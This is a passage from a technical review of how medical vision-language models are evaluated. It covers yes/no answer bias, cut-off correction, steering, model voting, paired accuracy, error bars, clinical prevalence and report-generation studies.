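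The single cut-off hardly helped, so a constant lean toward one answer was not the main problem. But the test may understate what a simple correction can do, because about a quarter of the English questions offer options A and B instead of "yes" and "no". The models tended to favor "yes" in one format and B in the other, so a separate cut-off for each format might have worked better.

A third method divides the probability of each answer by its probability when the model receives only the question. This corrects for the answer each question's wording suggests, without using the grouping. It raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 28.6% to 33.2% but lowered GPT-4o's from 40.5% to 37.6%.

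### A cut-off for pneumonia

In medicine, a single cut-off has worked well for a single question. Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, asked three models whether each of 624 chest X-rays from children showed pneumonia. They were mainly testing activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. They calculated the direction of the change by subtracting the average activity for 30 negative examples from the average for 30 positive ones.

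One version used statements about pneumonia, and another used X-rays with and without pneumonia. The control used affirmative and negative phrases unrelated to the disease. The table gives MedGemma's F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of "yes" answers that are right.

| MedGemma's F1 (%) | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off chosen on 100 other X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.6 | 89.1 |
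| Steered with statements about pneumonia | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Steered with X-rays | 85.9 | 89.9 |
| Steered with "yes" and "no" phrases | 87.3 | 88.7 |

MedGemma's main fault in recognizing pneumonia must have been saying "no" too often. With the ordinary cut-off, steering seemed to make it much better, but pushing it toward "yes" worked just as well. Moving the cut-off corrected the fault without steering, and none of the steered versions was then clearly better than the unsteered model.

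NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a chest X-ray model from Nvidia, seemed to be an exception. After the cut-off was chosen, its F1 was 76.9% without steering and 87.3% when steered with X-rays. However, 76.9% is also the score for answering "yes" to all 624 X-rays, 390 of which showed pneumonia. Without steering, the chosen cut-off had probably made the model answer "yes" to almost every X-ray. F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, so a tester who wants to remove a habit of saying "yes" should choose the cut-off by balanced or paired accuracy instead.

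NV-Reason also gave very little probability to "yes" and "no" as its first word, and steering raised that probability. Farina and colleagues therefore think part of the gain came from getting the model to answer in the required form. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025) found that first-word probabilities agreed closely with full answers in its tests on medical images, but a tester would need to check this for each model.

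### Shorter questions and votes

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. They asked each model yes/no questions and also asked for a full description and a list of possible diagnoses. The yes/no answers contained far fewer errors than the other responses, and Wang and Li recommend such questions as the easiest first defense against false findings.

The error rates on these questions are a poor guide, because 79% of the right answers are "yes".

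| Yes/no questions in *HalluCXR* | Answers with errors (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20.9 | 50.0 |
| BiomedCLIP | 27.6 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.0 | 54.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT made the fewest errors but mostly answered "yes" by default. Qwen2-VL tended to answer "no", with a sensitivity of 20.8% and a specificity of 88.8%. The short format reduced the number of errors without removing either habit.

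The main remedy in Wang and Li's study is a vote among six models. For each of 12 findings, they accepted the finding if enough of the models reported it. They also tried giving more weight to models whose stated confidence was more reliable, or to models with a better record on that finding. The next table gives sensitivity and specificity, calculated from their rates of missed and invented findings.

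| A finding counts if reported by | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model | 87.6 | 67.1 | 77.4 |
| At least two models | 70.0 | 85.1 | 77.6 |
| At least three models | 47.0 | 94.6 | 70.8 |
| Enough models, weighted by confidence | 64.2 | 90.1 | 77.2 |
| Enough models, weighted by record | 48.1 | 95.0 | 71.6 |

The last rule reduced invented findings by 84.8%, the headline result. That reduction is measured against the first rule, which accepts anything that even one model reports and so invents more findings than any single model would. Requiring more votes is another way of moving a cut-off, and it also raised missed findings from 12.4% to 51.9% and lowered balanced accuracy.

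A vote can add information if one model detects something another misses. Wang and Li don't report how these rules compare with each model alone on each finding, so we can't tell whether voting added information here.

They also suggest having a person check long answers, since longer answers contained more errors. This worked for descriptions and diagnoses but not for yes/no questions, where length predicted errors no better than chance.

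### Describing the image first

In the ProbMed paper, Yan and colleagues tried two longer prompts on GPT-4o and five open models. In the first, the model described the image and then received the question along with its own description. This raised overall scores by 6.51 points on average. LLaVA-Med-v1.5 rose from 40.19% to 54.55%, close to GPT-4o's 55.60% with the ordinary prompt, but GPT-4o's own score fell by 3.55 points. In the second, the models received a description written by GPT-4o, and the open models gained 9.44 points on average.

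Yan and colleagues conclude that poor visual understanding is the main limit on the open models. GPT-4o's descriptions give a weaker model information from the image that it may have missed. But the weaker model reads this information as text, as a model with no image could, so a higher score doesn't mean that it has become better at interpreting scans.

LLaVA-Med-v1.5 improved when given its own descriptions, which counts against the proposed explanation. The model had the same image and image encoder as before, so the descriptions could contain only what it could already extract, plus anything it made up. If the descriptions were correct, part of its problem was turning what it had detected into a "yes" or "no".

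The gains could also come from a change of habit, since a model's criterion can depend on the prompt. If LLaVA-v1 kept the same *d*′ but lost its lean toward "yes", it would pass a little over half of the VQA-RAD pairs instead of 25%, a much bigger improvement than the average gain from either prompt.

The overall scores can't show whether the habit was removed, partly because they include easy questions. Questions about scan type and organ each make up about 23% of a model's overall score. LLaVA-Med-v1.5 gained 14.36 points, but it could have gained about 17 by answering all of those questions correctly, without getting any more conditions or positions right. Yan and colleagues show the effect on each question type only in charts without exact values. They also chart how often the models answered "yes" and "no", but only for the ordinary prompt.

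A better test would include a third prompt with a description of another patient's scan, matched for organ and scan type. If that raised the score as much as the right description did, the content of the description would not explain the gain. The tester should also report accuracy on original and adversarial questions separately for each prompt, because a change of habit would raise one and lower the other, while better use of the image could raise both.

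Rewording the question did not reduce the habit in the most extreme case in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues. They blacked out the marked finding in 452 X-rays and counted how many correct answers changed. LLaVA-Med-7B changed none, with either the standard question or one phrased for a radiologist. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5% of its correct answers with the standard question and 36.9% with the radiologist version.

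### Rewarding answers that change with the image

Training can alter the model itself. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, from July 2026, describes a method that rewards a model for changing its answer when the image changes. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For each training question, they also looked for a "hard negative", a very similar image with a different recorded answer. The reward was

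1 if the answer is right + 0.5 if the answer differs between the real image and the hard negative

Suppose the right answer is "yes" for the real image and "no" for the hard negative. Answering "yes" and then "no" earns 1.5, and "yes" twice earns 1. Answering "no" and then "yes", which is wrong both times, still earns 0.5. On an evenly split set of yes/no questions, a model that always said "yes" would average 0.5, while one that flipped a coin each time would average 0.75. The reward therefore discourages constant answers, but a model can earn part of it without using the image.

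The choice of hard negatives may also be flawed. The search required the two images to have different recorded answers, but it is unclear from the description whether those answers were to the same question. If one image came with "Is there an effusion?" and the other with "Is the heart enlarged?", both could show an effusion, and the training would then reward the model for wrongly changing its answer.

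To measure reliance on the image, the researchers asked 400 questions from four medical benchmarks with the real image, a gray image, an image cut into small squares and shuffled, and no image. The table compares the original model, a version trained separately with rewards only for right answers to questions with images, and CORAL, the model trained with hard negatives.

| Result (%) | Original | Rewarded for right answers | CORAL |
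|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the real image | 56.5 | 58.8 | 63.3 |
| Right with a gray image | 43.5 | 46.3 | 51.0 |
| Right with a shuffled image | 43.8 | 48.8 | 46.8 |
| Right with no image | 34.5 | 54.8 | 50.8 |
| Same answer with the real and shuffled images | 51.8 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Wrong with the real image, right with the shuffled one | 14.0 | 13.3 | 6.0 |

CORAL gained 6.7 points with real images (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). It gained slightly more with gray images and 16.3 points with no image, so much of its improvement may have come from the text or from answering in the expected format. The training and test questions also came from some of the same benchmarks. A similar doubt applies to Ma and colleagues' further training on Med-R².

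The advantage of real over shuffled images grew from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but that increase could be due to chance. The last row of the table, which the researchers call the visual hallucination rate, shows a clearer improvement. Part of that improvement follows from the row above, because a model that changes its answer less often has fewer chances to go from wrong to right. The share of questions that the model got right with the real image and wrong with the shuffled one also fell, from 26.8% to 22.5%. CORAL's answers thus depended on the arrangement of the image less often, but when they did, the real image was more likely to lead to the right answer.

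None of these measures separates "yes" from "no" answers, so they can't show whether the training removed a lean toward either.

*NaturalBench* offers better evidence that training can make a model use images more. After training on half of the benchmark, GPT-4o got all four answers right about 10 percentage points more often on the other half, and LLaVA-1.5 improved by about 9 points. GPT-3.5, trained on the same questions and answers without the photographs, did no better than chance, so the wording alone can't explain the gains. But the two models may only have learned to use what they could already detect better. Scoring them with a new cut-off for each item, before and after training, would help test this, because those scores should rise if the models had become better at distinguishing the photographs.

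## How should paired results be reported, and what do they say about clinical use?

Readers can't interpret a paired accuracy without the counts used to calculate it. Even with those counts, paired accuracy doesn't predict how often a model would be right in a clinic, because a paired test has equal numbers of present and absent findings, while any given finding is absent in most patients. Sensitivity and specificity carry over to the clinic better, though both depend on which patients and questions the tester chose.

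### What to publish with a paired score

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist for studies that compare a test's results with patients' true conditions. It dates from 2003, and *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) revised it and set out 30 items that every such study should report. Yan and colleagues did not have to follow it because ProbMed is a benchmark, not a study of patients, but most of what a reader needs from a paired test has a counterpart in the checklist.

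| What a paired test should report | Nearest item in STARD 2015 |
|---|---|
| Number of pairs with each of the four outcomes | Table of test results against true conditions |
| Sensitivity and specificity for each type of question | Estimates of accuracy |
| Refusals and unreadable replies, as separate counts | Handling of indeterminate and missing results |
| Chance level and its derivation | None |
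| Scoring rule for images with several pairs | Methods for estimating accuracy |
| Uncertainty by image or patient | Precision, such as 95% confidence intervals |
| Source of the images and of the "no" labels | Selection of patients and choice of reference standard |

The four outcome counts contain more information than STARD's table, because sensitivity and specificity can be calculated from the counts but not the other way round. On the VQA-RAD pairs, Gemini Pro had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 64%, which are compatible with any paired accuracy from 26% to 62%. Its actual paired accuracy was 45%.

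If a model sometimes refuses, each question has three possible replies, so a three-by-three table would cover all nine combinations for a pair. Such a table would also have shown how many of GPT-4V's 70 failures on the original VQA-RAD questions were refusals.

Testers who report a chance level should state how the guesser is assumed to choose answers and how many images have one pair, two pairs and so on, so that readers can recalculate it. ProbMed published its chance levels without either detail, which made the error in them hard to find.

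Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues have since extended the checklist to AI, and the EQUATOR Network lists *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025) in its library. But according to Bossuyt and colleagues, studies reported an average of only 1.4 more items after the first version of STARD. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a 2026 review, notes that the AI-specific items make the checklist longer, which may discourage researchers from using it.

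### Error bars when questions share an image

The standard error measures how much a model's score would typically vary if a tester drew new sets of similar questions. For a share *s* of right answers among *n* independent questions, it is √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*).

Questions about the same image aren't independent, since one blurred X-ray can spoil every answer about it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for questions that come in groups:

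(corrected error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1 ÷ *n*²) × sum of (*sᵢ* − *s*)(*sⱼ* − *s*)

Here *sᵢ* is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if wrong. The sum covers every two different questions in the same group, in both orders. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the corrected error was about three times the ordinary one.

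Treating each adversarial pair as a group can lower the standard error of averaged accuracy as well as raise it. A program that always answers "yes" has an averaged accuracy of 50% on any sample of complete pairs, so its true standard error is zero. LLaVA-v1 came close to this on VQA-RAD, and grouping by pair lowers its standard error from 3.2 points to 2.1. GPT-4o more often got both answers right or both wrong, and grouping raises its standard error from 3.0 points to 3.4.

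Paired accuracy has one result per pair, so the correction matters only when several pairs share an image. Under ProbMed's all-questions rule, each image has one result per question type, and the image is the natural unit. Even images may not be independent. ChestX-ray14 has 112,000 X-rays from 30,000 patients, and the MedICaT figures come from 131,000 papers, many of which must have supplied more than one figure. Testers who know which images belong together can draw patients at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the score from all the results for the patients drawn, repeating this thousands of times. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* recommends this method for radiology.

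Small test sets need a different formula for error bars. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual one for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and VQA-RAD has only 118 pairs. LLaVA-Med passed four of them. The usual 95% interval for its pass rate runs from 0.1% to 6.7%, while the Wilson interval, which works better for small counts, runs from 1.3% to 8.4%.

Model rankings are also uncertain. GPT-4o passed 65 of the VQA-RAD pairs and Gemini Pro 53, a difference of 10 percentage points. If their results were unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 23 points, so the ranking could be due to chance. But models tend to fail on the same questions, which narrows the interval. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it would run from about 1 to 19 points. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question,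 which requires each model's individual answers.

### One thousand patients

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a finding, and that a model has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 30%, close to LLaVA-v1's figures on VQA-RAD. The model flags 48 of the 50 patients with the finding, but also 665 of the 950 without it, so only 48 of the 713 patients it flags, about 7%, have the finding. The table compares this model with one equally biased toward "no" and with a program that always answers "no".

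| 1,000 patients, 50 with the finding | Leans "yes" (96% sensitivity, 30% specificity) | Leans "no" (30% sensitivity, 96% specificity) | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the finding flagged | 48 | 15 | 0 |
| False alarms | 665 | 38 | 0 |
| Alarms that are right | 7% | 28% | No alarms |
| Accuracy on these patients | 33% | 93% | 95% |
| Original-only accuracy on a matching test | 96% | 30% | 0% |
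| Paired accuracy on a matching test | 26–30% | 26–30% | 0% |

The matching test is a set of pairs on which each program has the same sensitivity and specificity as in the clinic. The first model gets only 30% of the adversarial questions right, so it can pass at most 30% of the pairs. It gets 4% of the original questions wrong, so it can fail at most 4 of those 30 percentage points and must pass at least 26% of the pairs.

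The first two models could have the same paired accuracy, even though one gives the right answer for about 33% of the patients and the other for about 93%. Paired accuracy can't predict this difference because it gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. In the clinic, mistakes on absent findings have far more weight in overall accuracy because 95% of the patients don't have the finding.

Accuracy is also a poor guide in the clinic, because the most accurate of the three programs always says "no" and so never finds anyone who is ill. Even a reader with a sensitivity and specificity of 86% would be less accurate on these patients than that program, and about three-quarters of the reader's alarms would be false.

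With prevalence *p*, the share of patients who have the finding,

share of alarms that are right = *p* × sensitivity ÷ (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

If half of the patients had the finding, 58% of the first model's alarms would be right instead of 7%, and its accuracy would be 63%. Its paired accuracy on the matching test would not change.

A model with so many false alarms could still be useful. Of the 287 patients it clears, 285 (99.3%) don't have the finding, compared with 95% of patients in general. Doctors consider medical tests with this profile. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* works through one with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. Such a model might help to decide which scans can wait, but it would be useless for deciding whom to treat. STARD lists a test's intended use among the items researchers should report, and a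 paired score has no clinical meaning without one.

### Why sensitivity and specificity carry over better, but not perfectly

Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the finding, and specificity only from those who do not, so neither depends on how common the finding is, provided the mix of patients within each group stays the same. A tester can therefore measure both on balanced pairs and use the formula above to estimate the results in a clinic.

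A balanced test set also reduces the number of patients needed to measure sensitivity precisely. Only 50 of the 1,000 patients have the finding, so a measured sensitivity of 96% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 99%. Collecting 500 patients with the finding from the same clinic would mean examining about 10,000.

In practice, the patients within each group do change. Bossuyt and colleagues write that sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties". A hospital that receives patients with obvious symptoms sees more advanced disease than a family doctor does, and advanced disease is easier to detect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models this with a continuous trait that counts as disease above a threshold. As the average level of the trait falls, disease becomes rarer and milder. Sensitivity then falls and specificity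 rises, by as much as 30% in the simulation.

Sensitivity and specificity measured on ProbMed may not hold in clinical use. Most of its images come from figures in journal articles, which may well show clear or unusual examples, so sensitivity could be lower on routine scans. Most of the absent findings it asks about were picked at random, for images that show some other abnormality. In a clinic, many patients without the finding would have normal scans, while others would have a condition that closely resembles it. Specificity can fall sharply when the absent items are more plausible, as the POPE test on everyday photographs showed.

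*Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* (Çapar, Hasırcı and colleagues, 2026) is an example of fuller reporting. It followed the STARD reporting guideline and used 500 panoramic dental X-rays, each with a same-day 3D scan of the same patient. Three radiologists used the 3D scans to decide which of nine findings were present, so a "no" meant that someone had looked for the finding. Two other radiologists and three commercial models then assessed the X-rays.

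| Result (%) | Radiologists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.5–91.6 | 75.1–83.1 |
| Specificity | 92.0–93.0 | 88.0–90.0 |
| Accuracy | 91.8–92.9 | 86.8–89.0 |

Only 438 of the 4,500 decisions concerned a finding that was present, so always answering "no" would be correct 90.3% of the time, more often than any of the models. It would also miss every finding, so the models' sensitivities show what they add over that baseline. Çapar and colleagues calculated uncertainty by resampling whole patients. They caution that their figures don't apply directly to routine care, because they deliberately included many patients with findings.

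Estimating a model's performance in routine care requires testing it on consecutive cases. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*, a 2026 study that followed the STARD-AI reporting guideline, used the first 1,000 consecutive chest X-rays from outpatients and family doctors' referrals in each of three parts of Glasgow's health service.

### From yes/no answers to written reports

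Radiologists write reports, deciding what to look for, what to mention and how to describe it, and seldom answer isolated yes/no questions. Yan and colleagues list the lack of report writing as a limitation of ProbMed, and no published study appears to have tested whether paired scores predict the quality of reports. A direct test would use the same scans for both tasks and check whether models that answer both paired questions about a finding correctly also report it correctly.

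There is reason to doubt that a model's score on direct questions can stand in for a score on its reports. In *ReportQA*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models write reports on X-rays and CT scans, then had a second language model answer about 100 questions per report using only the report's text. They also put such questions to the original models directly. The models strongly tended to treat findings as absent when writing reports, even when given no image, but mildly tended to treat them as present when answering questions. A model that says "yes" too often on ProbMed might therefore still leave findings out of its reports.

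Shi and colleagues suggest that the training data caused the difference, since real reports contain many routine statements of normal findings, while questions tend to name abnormalities. In their tests on brain CT scans, models from the Qwen3.5 family also did better at answering questions than at writing reports. A good score on questions could therefore overstate how well a model writes reports. Across all the models, accuracy was highest on whether a finding was present. It was often near zero on details that ProbMed doesn't cover, such as a lesion's margin or how long it had been there.

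In a study of emergency patients, accuracy on individual findings was somewhat related to report quality. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), by Lim, Lee and colleagues, used chest X-rays from 478 patients who also had a CT scan that day. Three radiologists rated reports by five models and by the hospital's own radiologists, without knowing the source of each.

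| Result (%) | AIRead | Lingshu | Hospital radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable with at most minor changes | 84.5 | 41.1 | 74.3 |
| Clearly written | 82.9 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| Sensitivity for lung opacity | 77.8 | 16.3 | Not compared here |
| Specificity for lung opacity | 70.6 | 89.1 | Not compared here |

In the study by Lim and colleagues, Lingshu missed most of the cloudy areas in the lungs seen on CT, and its reports were the least acceptable, although they were among the most clearly written. This supports measuring sensitivity and specificity, but the researchers calculated both from the finished reports, not from a separate set of questions. Two of the researchers have positions at Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. A doctors' strike may also have made the hospital's reports worse.

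The reports contained errors that yes/no questions can't reveal. For example, in 17.4% of the ratings of MAIRA-2's reports, the rater noted that the report included information a single frontal X-ray couldn't have provided, such as a comparison with an earlier scan.

Evaluations of model-written reports also need a baseline that ignores the image. *RadMatch* (2026) counts clinically significant errors in reports and compares models with a template report, much as a yes/no test might compare them with a program that always answers "no". Most of the 13 CT models did no better than the template. The best chest X-ray models averaged 0.37 significant errors per report on one collection and 2.08 on another, but the first consisted mostly of normal X-rays, so there was less to miss. Three models beat the template on the harder collection. One of them, CheXagent-2, is a later version of the model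 that did best on ProbMed's questions about chest X-ray conditions. This is consistent with a link between answering paired questions well and writing accurate reports, but a single pair of related models is very little evidence.
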